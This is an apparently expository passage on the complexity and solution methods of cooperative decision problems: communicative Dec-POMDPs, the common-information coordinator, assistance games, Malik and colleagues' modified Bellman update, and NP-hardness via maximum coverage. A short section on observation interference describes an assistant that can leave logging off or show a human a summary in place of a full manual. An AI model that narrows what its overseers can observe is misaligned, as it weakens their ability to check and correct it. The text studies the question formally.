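*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) kept the interactions and added messages. At each step, every agent makes an observation, sends a message, receives the others' messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and all the agents know this.

Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages are free and can carry a complete observation, no policy does better than reporting every observation truthfully. A team that shares everything can do as well as any team that stays silent, sends summaries or lies, because each member can work out what messages the other team's policy would have produced and respond as that policy would have.

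With full reporting, all the agents have the same information, so a planner can treat them as one agent with all the sensors and all the actions. In the tiger problem, agent 1 no longer has to guess what agent 2 heard. If both hear the tiger on the left at the first step, both assign a 97% probability to it being there. If they hear it on different sides, both go back to 50%. Agent 1 also knows whether agent 2 will then open a door, because it knows agent 2's policy and everything that policy depends on.

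The single agent faces a POMDP in general, and an MDP if the combined observations determine the state. Pynadath and Tambe classified team problems by what the agents see and what messages cost. Each problem is complete for the class shown:

| What the agents observe | Free messages | No messages, or messages with arbitrary costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P |
| Combined observations determine the state | P | NEXP |
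| Combined observations leave the state uncertain | PSPACE | NEXP |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the first and last rows, where the agents have nothing to tell each other. In the middle rows, free messages remove the difficulty caused by private observations. The problem is then as hard as it would be for a single agent, and even a polynomial-time algorithm may be too slow if there are very many states.

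### The price of a message

If sending a message carries a penalty, the general problem is NEXP-complete again, because the penalty can be so high that no agent would ever send one. Problems with penalized messages therefore include every problem without messages. For the same reason, Goldman and Zilberstein found that Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations remain NP-complete when messages carry a penalty.

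This argument depends on very large penalties for sending messages. If the penalties are small, agents can report everything at every step. They then lose at most the total penalty compared with the best possible policy, because no policy can do better with penalized messages than the best policy does with free ones. For example, if two agents each send one message per step for 20 steps, with a penalty of 0.01 per message, they lose at most 0.4. Finding this nearly optimal policy is no harder than solving the problem with free messages.

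An exactly optimal policy has to specify when a message's benefit outweighs the penalty for sending it. An agent that receives no message can then infer that the other saw nothing worth reporting, so the agents again have to reason about each other's private observations.

The penalty for sending messages can also affect what agents should say. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that if every message reduces the team's reward by the same amount and the combined observations determine the state, no language is better than exchanging observations. If longer messages carry a larger penalty, a rover may do better to send only one coordinate, or its distance from a landmark.

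They also showed how to replace messages with ordinary actions that the other agent can see. The translation adds one bit to the state, which switches the agents between communication steps and action steps. Mathematically, showing someone an object can therefore serve the same purpose as sending a message.

In an assistance game, both players see the full state and each other's actions, as if they had communicated these freely, but only the human sees the preference parameter θ. If she had a free message for every element of Θ, she could state her preference at the start, and the rest of the game would be an MDP. In the six-dish kitchen, however, she has only two objects with which to distinguish the dishes. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, revealing the recipe may also require her to prepare a different ingredient from the one she would otherwise have prepared next.

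## How does common information turn the game into a single-agent problem?

When teammates can send messages without penalty, they can share everything they know, so none of them has private information. The common-information approach also covers teams whose members still have some. It plans using what all the players know, and instead of choosing actions directly, it chooses rules that map each player's private information to an action.

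### A coordinator who knows less than the players

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, introduce the method with a small team problem. Two players both see a common bit, and each also sees a private bit before choosing one of two actions. The cost depends on both actions and on a hidden fact that the bits give some information about. A strategy for one player is a table with four entries, one for each combination of common and private bit. Each player therefore has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 16² = 256 pairs of strategies.

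An imaginary coordinator sees only the common bit. Because good actions also depend on the private bits, it gives each player a prescription, which is a table from private information to actions. Each table has two entries here, so there are four possible tables per player and 16 pairs. The coordinator finds the best pair separately for each value of the common bit, which takes 32 evaluations instead of 256.

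Both players know which case they are in, so the two cases can be solved separately. The entries within a prescription must be solved together. Player 1 does not know player 2's private bit, so player 1's best action depends on player 2's whole table.

### Partial history sharing

To extend this idea to many steps, Nayyar and colleagues give each player a private memory and add a shared memory that everyone can read. After each step, every player moves a fixed part of its private information into the shared memory. How much moves can vary from nothing to everything. They call this partial history sharing, and Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, state the conditions as follows:

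- The common information is what every player knows now and will still know at every later step. It therefore never shrinks.
- A player's next private information depends on its current private information, its action and its new observation, but not otherwise on the common information.
- The number of possible values of the private information stays below some fixed limit. This matters only when the horizon is infinite.

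The first condition gives the coordinator a perfect memory, which it needs to compute each belief from the previous one. The second keeps the coordinator's problem from growing, because if players could copy old common information into their private memories, the hidden state would have to include the entire common history.

At each step, the coordinator sees the common information and picks prescriptions δ₁ and δ₂. Player 1, whose private information is l₁, then takes the action δ₁(l₁), and player 2 does the same with its own table. From the coordinator's point of view, this is a POMDP:

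- The hidden state is (s, l₁, l₂), the state of the world together with both players' private information.
- An action is a pair of prescriptions.
- An observation is whatever has just become common information, written z.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP because the hidden state and the prescriptions determine both players' actions. The probabilities of what happens next therefore depend only on the current hidden state and the prescriptions the coordinator chooses. In the tiger problem, the coordinator's belief is a joint distribution over the tiger's location and the sounds each agent has heard.

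The coordinator updates its belief b with Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′, l₁′, l₂′) ∝ Σ b(s, l₁, l₂) · P(s′, l₁′, l₂′, z | s, l₁, l₂, δ₁(l₁), δ₂(l₂)),

where the sum runs over all hidden states (s, l₁, l₂). The best prescriptions then come from a dynamic program of the usual kind. With k steps left and V₀ = 0,

Vₖ(b) = max over (δ₁, δ₂) of [ R(b, δ₁, δ₂) + Σ_z P(z | b, δ₁, δ₂) · Vₖ₋₁(b_z) ],

where R(b, δ₁, δ₂) is the expected immediate reward and b_z is the updated belief after observing z. The only difference from an ordinary POMDP is that the maximum is over tables. Mahajan and Mannan argue that this is unavoidable. If one dynamic program is to tell every player what to do, it can use only information that every player has. If it then chose plain actions, the players would have to ignore their private information.

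### Why the players don't need a real coordinator

The coordinator is imaginary, and the players can do just as well without it. A coordinator can reproduce any pair of player policies by filling the common information into both and handing each player the table that remains, which is that player's prescription. The players can also reproduce any strategy of the coordinator. Each knows the common information and the coordinator's strategy, so each can work out the first pair of prescriptions, then the second, and so on up to the present. Each then looks up its private information in its own table to find its action.

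Nayyar and colleagues prove the equivalence by running both systems on the same random events. The first actions match, so the next states and memories match, so the next actions match, and so on. Both systems therefore have the same expected cost, and an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives an optimal pair of policies for the players.

This requires the players to agree in advance on the coordinator's strategy, including how to choose between equally good prescriptions. If two players broke a tie differently, each would be wrong about which prescription the other was following.

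The players must also adopt this kind of policy together. Nayyar and colleagues point out that improving one player's policy at a time would not show that the coordinator's belief is enough. If player 2's policy responds to every detail of the common history, player 1 may need those details to predict player 2, even though they would do at least as well if both responded only to the belief.

### When the method helps

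According to Mahajan and Mannan, the approach applies to every decentralised problem with a finite horizon. It makes some of them much easier and others no easier, depending on how much information the players keep private.

If the players have identical information, a prescription has a single entry and is just an action. The coordinator then faces the same POMDP as a team whose members share all their observations. If the players share nothing, the coordinator never observes anything, and each prescription needs an entry for every private history. After five sounds in the tiger problem, an agent could have heard any of 32 sequences. With three actions available, each agent has 3³² possible prescriptions, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

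Even a little private information can give the coordinator too many choices for a standard POMDP solver. Tang, Nayyar and Jain (2023), in *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach*, consider a version of the tiger problem in which the agents share their information after one step. The coordinator has 3¹⁴ choices per step, about 4.8 million. With three doors instead of two, it has 4²⁶, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, and most computers would run out of memory before a standard solver could start.

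In one of the easier cases, described by Mahajan and Mannan, two devices transmit over the same channel, and each can store one packet. Each device knows whether it has a packet, and both find out afterwards who transmitted. A device without a packet can't transmit, so a prescription only has to specify whether a device with a packet should. With two devices, the coordinator has four choices per step.

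That example depends on packets arriving at the two devices independently. Each device's past packets then give it no extra information about the other device, so it can forget them. If the arrivals were correlated, the whole history of packets could matter, and the private information would keep growing. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) generalises this by replacing private histories with summaries that are sufficient for making decisions. The size of the planning problem then depends on the size of the summaries.

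The common information can also become too large to plan with. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) bounds the time needed to find a nearly optimal plan for several patterns of sharing. The bound is the number of values that a compressed form of the common information can take, multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and private-information values.

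Dec-POMDPs in general therefore stay as hard as before, and the coordinator pays the price in the size of the prescriptions.

### The assistance game's single secret

In an assistance game, this reduction takes much less computation. Both players see every state (assumption 3) and every action (assumption 4), so the entire history of play is common information. They also start with the same prior and know the same rules (assumption 5). The only private information is the human's knowledge of θ, which never changes (assumption 2), so her private information doesn't grow.

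The robot's prescription is therefore a single action, aᴿ. The human's prescription δ is a table that assigns an action to each θ in Θ. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the coordinator could choose "the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and the robot prepares bread".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this construction to prove that every assistance game has an equivalent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each pair (s, θ). The proof uses each of the remaining assumptions. The coordinator can maximise a single expected reward because both players have the same reward function (assumption 1). The players can follow its strategy without further discussion because they agreed on it beforehand (assumption 6). With one human (assumption 7), the coordinator has only one table over preferences to choose.

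The coordinator sees s, so it is uncertain only about θ. Its belief b(θ) is also the robot's belief, because the robot knows exactly what the coordinator knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some optimal policy pair depends on the history only through the current state and the robot's belief. The human's action depends on θ as well, and with a finite horizon both policies also depend on the number of steps left.

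The belief update is unusually simple. Suppose the human takes action aᴴ. The coordinator rules out every θ for which the prescription called for a different action, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. The next state of the world provides no further evidence, because its probability depends on the actions and not directly on θ. The dynamic program becomes

Vₖ(s, b) = max over (δ, aᴿ) of Σ_θ b(θ) · [ R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), aᴿ) · Vₖ₋₁(s′, b_δ(θ)) ],

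where b_δ(θ) is the belief after the human takes action δ(θ).

### The six dishes again

In the six-dish game, the coordinator starts by giving the human a table that assigns a spoon or a fork to each dish. There are 64 such tables. Once an object is on the counter, the coordinator picks a kit for the robot.

The best tables assign one object to dishes 1 to 3 and the other to dishes 4 to 6. The robot can then always pick the right kit, so these tables have a value of 1.

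Other tables do worse. If the human puts down a spoon for dishes 2 to 5 and a fork for dishes 1 and 6, kit C always succeeds after a spoon, but no kit succeeds more than half the time after a fork. The value is 4/6 · 1 + 2/6 · 1/2 = 5/6. If she uses a spoon for even-numbered dishes and a fork for odd-numbered ones, the best kit succeeds two times out of three after either object, so the value is 2/3, the same as if she always put down a spoon.

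The coordinator evaluates 64 tables, with two objects and three kits for each, which makes 384 small calculations. There are 576 pairs of policies, so the saving is modest. All of the saving comes from the robot's side, because the coordinator can find the best kit after a spoon and the best kit after a fork separately. There is no saving on the human's side, because she acts only once and a prescription is therefore her entire policy.

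Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|^|Aᴴ| policy pairs in a single round of their game. If each player has ten actions, the second factor is ten billion. The coordinator can replace it with 100 combinations of a human action and a response, but the first factor remains.

### What the "exponential decrease" amounts to

When both players act at every step, the coordinator has |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| choices per step. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, each player can prepare one of three ingredients or nothing, so two recipes give 4² · 4 = 64 choices. Ten recipes would give 4¹⁰ · 4, or about 4.2 million. In the original reduction, the number of possible tables for the human is exponential in |Θ|, though Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid searching through all of them.

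Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless describe the reduction as an "exponential decrease" in complexity. The decrease is relative to a general Dec-POMDP, where the coordinator's hidden state includes each player's history of private observations. If each of two players has two possible observations per step, there are 2⁴⁰ possible pairs of histories after 20 steps, or about a trillion. In the assistance game, θ replaces those histories, and it has |Θ| possible values however long the game lasts.

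The number of prescriptions falls even more sharply. In the general problem, a table needs an entry for each private history, so its length is exponential in the number of steps and the number of possible tables is doubly exponential. In the assistance game, a table always has |Θ| entries, so the number of possible tables is exponential in |Θ|.

The total running time falls in the same way, to singly exponential. Since the human's actions only rule out preferences, each later belief is the initial one restricted to some subset of Θ. For a given starting state, the dynamic program therefore needs at most |S| · 2^|Θ| combinations of state and belief at each step, and it can try every prescription and robot action at each combination within singly exponential time. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes the difference between POMDPs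 and Dec-POMDPs as "essentially exponential" against "essentially doubly exponential".

The reduction lowers only an upper bound on the game's complexity, because the NEXP-hardness of Dec-POMDPs in general does not imply that assistance games are as hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may still be very challenging, partly because it has a much larger set of actions.

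### Why the game is in PSPACE

Finite-horizon POMDPs are in PSPACE, but that result assumes that the input lists every action, and the coordinator has exponentially many. A short argument shows that assistance games are still in PSPACE, provided that the input lists Θ and the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input.

A computer can search the common histories depth first, following one possible course of the game to its end before going back to try another. At each point it does the following:

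1. It writes down one prescription for the human and one action for the robot, and calculates their immediate expected reward.
2. For each human action and next state that could follow, it calls the same procedure to find the best expected reward from there on.
3. It adds up the results, keeps the total if it is the best so far, erases the rest and moves on to the next prescription.

The computer stores only one course of the game at a time. For each step, it needs a prescription with |Θ| entries, a weight for each θ, and a few running totals. For sixty dishes and a horizon of 20, the prescriptions have 1,200 entries in total. Each weight is a product of probabilities from the input, with one factor for each step so far, so the weights and totals can be written exactly in polynomially many digits. The search therefore needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time, since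 sixty dishes and two objects already give 2⁶⁰ prescriptions at a single point.

The same conclusion follows from splitting each prescription into a series of ordinary choices. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) does this for a game in which two players compete. In an assistance game, the coordinator would choose the human's action for the first θ, then for the second, and so on, without observing anything in between. The hidden state records only the action chosen for the true θ. The coordinator then picks the robot's action, and the environment moves to its next state. The series has the same length for every θ, so the coordinator can't infer anything about θ from its length.

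This produces an ordinary POMDP of polynomial size, so the standard PSPACE result applies. The POMDP has at most as many actions as the human or the robot, whichever has more, and its horizon is |Θ| + 1 times as long. In the kitchen with ten recipes, the coordinator makes eleven choices with four options each instead of one choice among 4.2 million. The number of possible plans is still exponential, because the coordinator can combine its eleven choices in 4.2 million ways.

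## How much does it help that the human knows everything the robot knows?

The coordinator in an assistance game has to search through |Aᴴ|^|Θ| tables for the human because it plans with only the robot's information. The human has seen every state and action that the robot has seen, and she also knows θ. She can calculate the robot's belief and, if she knows its plan, predict how it will respond to anything she does. The robot can't predict her in the same way, because her next action depends on θ. Malik and colleagues used this difference in information to avoid searching through the tables.

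### Fixing the robot's plan first

The method uses conditional plans. A conditional plan for the robot, σ = (aᴿ, v), consists of an action aᴿ to take now and a rule v that picks the next plan based on the human's action and the resulting state. In the kitchen, one such plan is to prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepares bread, or tomatoes if she prepares tomatoes.

Value iteration, a standard way to solve POMDPs, builds these plans backwards from the last step. It first lists the one-step plans, then combines them into two-step plans, and so on. For each plan it stores α(s, θ), the expected reward from following the plan in state s when the preference is θ. The robot then follows the plan with the highest average α, weighted by its belief about θ.

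Suppose the robot follows σ and the human takes action aᴴ. The expected reward from then on is her Q-value for that action:

Q(s, θ, aᴴ) = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α′(s′, θ),

where α′ belongs to the plan that v picks after aᴴ and s′. Value iteration has already calculated α′, because that plan starts one step later. The two versions of the Bellman update, the calculation that gives each plan its value, differ in how they use Q:

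| | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| What a plan contains | δ, aᴿ and v | aᴿ and v |
| Value of the plan, α(s, θ) | Q(s, θ, δ(θ)) | max over aᴴ of Q(s, θ, aᴴ) |
| Choices for the current step with four actions each and ten recipes | about 4.2 million | 4 |

The standard update tries every table δ. The modified update finds the human's best action for each θ separately. Both lead to the same optimum because, for a fixed robot plan,

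max over δ of Σ_θ b(θ) · Q(s, θ, δ(θ)) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max over aᴴ of Q(s, θ, aᴴ).

Each term on the left uses only the table's entry for its own θ, so the entries can be chosen one at a time. In the coordinator's dynamic program, they had to be chosen together, because the robot's response to bread depended on its belief after seeing bread, which depended on every recipe whose entry was "bread". Once v fixes the response to bread, changing what the human does for soup has no effect on what happens when she wants a sandwich.

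Malik and colleagues proved that value iteration with the modified update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game. They also proved that the update reduces the time and memory needed for each step by a factor on the order of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

In the six-dish game, the robot has nine plans, one for each way of assigning a kit to the spoon and a kit to the fork. The plan "kit A after a spoon, kit B after a fork" is the robot's half of the pair that always succeeds. If the plan is "kit C after a spoon, kit A after a fork", the human should use the fork for dish 1 and the spoon for dishes 2 to 5. Neither works for dish 6, so the value is 5/6. Checking two objects for six dishes under nine plans takes 108 look-ups. With sixty dishes it takes 1,080, whereas there would be 2⁶⁰ tables assigning an object to each dish.

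The method considers every robot plan together with the human's best response to it, so it can't get stuck at a suboptimal pair of policies, as can happen when improving one policy at a time.

### The number of plans

The second theorem is about one step of value iteration, and the number of plans can still explode from step to step. If there are N plans for the remaining steps, and the actions determine the next state, then there are |Aᴿ| · N^|Aᴴ| plans that start one step earlier, because v can pick any of the N plans after each human action. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three actions, counting doing nothing. With two recipes, the number of plans before any pruning is:

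| Steps | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 531,441 | 81 |
| 3 | about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.6 million |
| 4 | about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Value iteration discards plans that are not the best for any belief, which often shortens the list a great deal but is not guaranteed to.

The six-dish game is small partly because it has only two objects. With ten objects and ten kits, the robot would have ten billion plans for a single round, and the modified update has to list them. The coordinator doesn't, but it has to search through the human's tables, which the modified update avoids.

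### The kitchen in 2018

Malik and colleagues tested the update on larger versions of their kitchen, using a machine with 16 GB of memory. With two ingredients, exact value iteration took the following times:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
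| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update was about 60 times faster with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. These gains are larger than the per-step factors of 3² = 9 and 3³ = 27, probably because a shorter list of plans at one step also leaves fewer combinations to try at the step before.

Adding ingredients made the problem harder than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. This fits the count of plans above, because each new ingredient gives the human another action.

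The researchers also built the update into two approximate methods. One of them, point-based value iteration, keeps plans only for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour, the standard and modified versions of this method both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients. The standard version's value fell to 0 with five ingredients, while the modified version still reached the maximum with five, six and seven.

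The other method, POMCP, estimates the value of actions by simulating many ways the game could go. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version averaged 0.63 and the standard one 0.43. The results varied widely (±0.22 and ±0.18), so this comparison is weaker evidence than the run times.

One of the solved kitchens had about 10¹⁰ states, but a large number of states is not the main obstacle for these methods. In a second test, a human and a Mars rover took turns moving the rover around a five-by-five grid with four rocks, and only the human knew which rocks were valuable. Standard POMCP ran out of memory as soon as the rover could make more than one move per turn. The modified version could handle two moves per turn for each player, but took up to two hours.

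The researchers also limited the horizon to two steps in a pilot study with twelve people, because they could solve longer games only approximately. A robot that expected the human to teach it did better than one that expected the human to act as if alone when there were five recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. The participants knew which robot was which, and the researchers called the study very preliminary.

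The optimal plans include teaching. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or a soup, and the robot starts by preparing meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a move if she were cooking alone, but here the robot learns from it to prepare bread next. The two could equally well have agreed that she would prepare bread to signal a sandwich, so the optimal pair of plans is not unique.

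### A human who makes mistakes

The modified update needs the human's Q-values, but it doesn't need her to choose the action with the highest one. Malik and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average:

α(s, θ) = Σ_aᴴ π(aᴴ) · Q(s, θ, aᴴ),

where π(aᴴ) is the probability that she takes action aᴴ, given her Q-values. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which π(aᴴ) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, θ, aᴴ)). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the best action more and more reliably. Each update costs as much as before. Unlike under a fixed human model, her behaviour still depends on the robot's plan, because the plan determines her Q-values.

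Suppose the robot in the six-dish game prepares kit A after a spoon and kit B after a fork. For every dish, one object then has a Q-value of 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, the human picks the right object 73% of the time, which is better than the 67% the robot gets by always preparing kit C. With β = 0.5, she picks it only 62% of the time, so the robot should ignore the object and prepare kit C. The two strategies do equally well at β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

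The proof that the update is optimal assumes that the human chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so it doesn't apply to noisy humans. Suppose that β = 1, a good action leads to a reward of 4, and a mistake leads to a reward of 2. The human makes the mistake 12% of the time and gets 3.76 on average. If the robot responded so badly to the mistake that the reward was 0, she would make it only 1.8% of the time and would get 3.93 on average. Value iteration might discard this response as inferior, even though it belongs to the better plan.

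In Malik and colleagues' tests, the robot's success depended far more on whether the human taught it than on whether it expected her to make mistakes. The tests simulated a human and a robot in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the human taught the robot but made Boltzmann-style mistakes, a robot trained to expect a perfectly rational human prepared the right recipe 96.1% of the time, and one trained to expect mistakes did so 96.9% of the time. When she made mistakes and also acted as if the robot were not learning from her, the figures fell to 36% and 41%.

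### A robot that sees less

Assumption 3, that both players see the full state, is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose the robot can't see into the fridge, while the human sees the whole kitchen and everything the robot's camera picks up. The common information is then what the robot has observed, and the human's private information is the current state and θ. She may also remember earlier states, but they don't help her predict future rewards or the robot's actions once she knows the current state, θ and the robot's observations.

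A prescription for the human is now a table that assigns an action to each pair (s, θ), so it has |S| · |Θ| entries. The coordinator's depth-first search works as before. For each step, it stores one such table and one weight per pair, so the problem is still in PSPACE if the horizon is polynomial in the size of the input.

It is also PSPACE-hard, because it contains every POMDP. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that exact POMDP planning is PSPACE-hard even when observations are deterministic. Adding a human who sees everything but has only one possible action and one possible preference turns any POMDP into a game of this kind. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* uses a similar dummy agent in a hardness proof. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete. In the worst case, the human's knowledge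 of where everything is doesn't help the robot, because she may have no way to communicate it.

The idea behind the modified update still applies. Once the robot's plan is fixed, we can find the human's best action separately for each pair (s, θ). With twenty states, ten recipes and four actions, this takes 200 choices among four actions at each step, instead of a search through 4²⁰⁰ tables.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define a robot without private information as one whose observations the human can always work out from her own. They proved that the human and such a robot can act optimally without the robot ever choosing an action that gives her a less informative view than another action with the same effects and rewards.

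In one example, an assistant tries to install a software package on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the package is there and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running the experiment, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a successful installation, and the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.5.

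This result also depends on the human choosing well. Emmons and colleagues describe a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 choosing between two command options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. If the assistant shows her the full manual, she knows the exact values and earns 3.86 on average, because she often chooses wrongly when the better option is worth only 1. If it shows her a short summary that says only which option is better, she earns 3.93 on average, because she always chooses as if that option were worth 4, its average value.

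### When the better-informed player is also uncertain

So far the human has known the full state. *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing* (Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet, 2020) studies the case where neither agent does. Agent 1 sees everything that agent 2 sees and does, and also makes observations that agent 2 never learns about.

They proved that agent 1 can act optimally using only its belief about the state and what it knows of agent 2's information. Agent 2 needs a probability distribution over the beliefs that agent 1 might hold. If the agents' combined observations determine the state, agent 1 has no uncertainty left, so agent 2 needs only a belief about the state. Malik and colleagues solved this case.

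Xie and colleagues also generalised the modified update. Their version improves the current pair of policies at one such distribution, in time proportional to the number of beliefs agent 1 might hold times the number of joint actions times the number of joint observations. A single update therefore takes polynomial time, but the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

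They tested it on six standard problems with a horizon of ten. In the tiger problem, the agents earned about 15.2 when they shared nothing and 37.5 when agent 1 also heard what agent 2 heard. Their fastest algorithm solved the version with one-sided sharing in 2.3 seconds, whereas a leading solver for general Dec-POMDPs took 66 seconds on the version without sharing. Sharing helped much less elsewhere. In a box-pushing problem, it raised the value only from 223.7 to 228.0.

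The fastest algorithm saved time by storing only the most recent part of agent 2's history. One step of memory was enough to find an optimal or nearly optimal solution in most of the problems, but the tiger problem needed seven. With less memory, the algorithm sometimes calculated an upper bound on the value that was below its lower bound, so at least one of the bounds was wrong.

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* to a chain of players, each of whom knows everything the players below know. One of their examples is a line of self-driving vehicles in which each vehicle sends the one behind it both its own data and the data it has received from the vehicles ahead. With the later policies held fixed, the planner can plan a single step by going through the players one at a time, from the least informed to the best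 informed. It can choose each player's action separately for each history, because every better-informed player will know which history occurred.

This reduces the time for one step from doubly exponential to linear in the number of players, the number of actions and the size of the resulting decision tree. In a problem where devices share a radio channel for 30 steps, Peralez and colleagues updated a plan for ten players in 140 seconds. Trying every combination exceeded the 30-minute limit with four players, and a method based on integer programming exceeded it with five.

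However, the decision tree can be exponentially large, and the running time given for the whole algorithm is exponential in both the horizon and the number of players. The running time also depends on how many probability distributions the algorithm samples, and the guaranteed accuracy improves only as the samples become denser. These results make individual planning steps much faster, but they don't place the general problem with one-sided or hierarchical information in a lower complexity class than NEXP.

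## Why is the game still hard when only the preference is private?

In the six-dish game, each player acts once, and the only private information is which dish the human wants. The object she puts down has no effect on the cooking. The players only have to agree on a code, meaning which dishes share a signal. Choosing the best code is still NP-hard in general, so assistance games can be hard even without long horizons.

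### Two kits for six dishes

Kit A serves dishes 1 to 3, kit B serves dishes 4 to 6, and kit C serves dishes 2 to 5. Because the human has two objects, the robot can use at most two different kits. Once the players have picked two kits, the rest of the code is easy, because the human puts down whichever object leads the robot to use a kit that serves her dish. The problem is therefore to find the two kits that together serve the most dishes.

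Without a signal, the best kit is C, which succeeds 4/6 of the time. The best pair is A and B, which has a value of 1 and doesn't include C. Keeping C and adding the kit that serves the most remaining dishes raises the value only to 5/6, because dishes 1 and 6 remain and A and B serve one each.

There are only three pairs of kits to compare here. With 100 kits and 20 objects, there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 different kits.

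### Maximum coverage

Choosing the kits is an example of the maximum coverage problem. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the task is to choose k sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that one-round assistance games are NP-hard by turning any such problem into a game:

- Each element becomes a preference, and all preferences are equally likely.
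- Each set becomes a robot action.
- The human has k actions, which serve only as signals.
- The reward is 1 if the robot picks a set that contains the human's element, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose k sets cover 90 of 100 elements. The players can assign one signal to each set. The human sends the signal for the first set that contains her element, and the robot picks that set. They succeed 90% of the time.

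Conversely, any deterministic robot policy has one response to each of the k signals, so it uses at most k sets. Whatever the human does, the robot can succeed only if one of those sets contains her element. So if a policy succeeds 90% of the time, its sets cover at least 90 elements. The best policy and the best choice of sets therefore have the same value, and a computer can quickly convert one into the other.

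Allowing random policies doesn't remove this difficulty. For any human policy, a computer can work out which robot action has the highest expected reward after each signal. The resulting deterministic robot policy does at least as well as any random one.

The one-round game is also in NP, because a pair of policies has only |Θ| + |Aᴴ| entries and a computer can quickly calculate the pair's value. The game is therefore NP-complete, even if every reward is 0 or 1 and all preferences are equally likely.

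### The 63% threshold

The method that started with kit C is a greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the set that covers the most new elements. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) gives the standard proof that it always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best k sets cover.

At any point, adding all k of the best sets would close the gap between the current coverage and the optimum. So one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is less than 1/e.

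With two signals, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 75% of the optimum, and it reaches 83% in the six-dish game. It can fall to 75% in a game with eight dishes where kit A serves dishes 1 to 4, B serves 5 to 8 and C serves 3 to 6. Each kit serves four dishes, so the algorithm may choose C first. Adding either A or B then brings the total to six dishes, while A and B together would serve all eight.

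Feige also proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e for every k. The proof, like the tiling game, involves questioning provers who cannot talk to one another, but the questions are about a logical formula. The elements come in blocks, and each block can be cut in many ways into p equal pieces, where p is the number of provers. Each prover's answer selects a piece.

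If the formula is satisfiable, the p provers can give consistent answers, and their pieces together cover the whole block. If it is far from satisfiable, their answers usually clash, and the pieces come from different ways of cutting the block. Each new piece then covers only 1/p of what remains, so p pieces cover 1 − (1 − 1/p)ᵖ of the block. This is about 65% with ten provers and approaches 63% as the number of provers grows.

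An algorithm that guaranteed 70% of the optimum in assistance games could therefore distinguish satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues thus conclude that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in a one-round game is NP-hard.

The game is no longer hard if the number of signals is fixed. With two signals and 100 robot actions, there are only 10,000 robot plans to check. Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* that brute force solves maximum coverage in about mᵏ steps, where m is the number of sets and k is the number to choose.

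### Diminishing returns

The greedy algorithm works reasonably well because kits have diminishing returns. Kit A serves three dishes if it is the first kit, but after kit C it adds only dish 1. In general, a function f on sets is submodular if, whenever S is part of T and x is outside T,

f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S).

In other words, adding x to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one.

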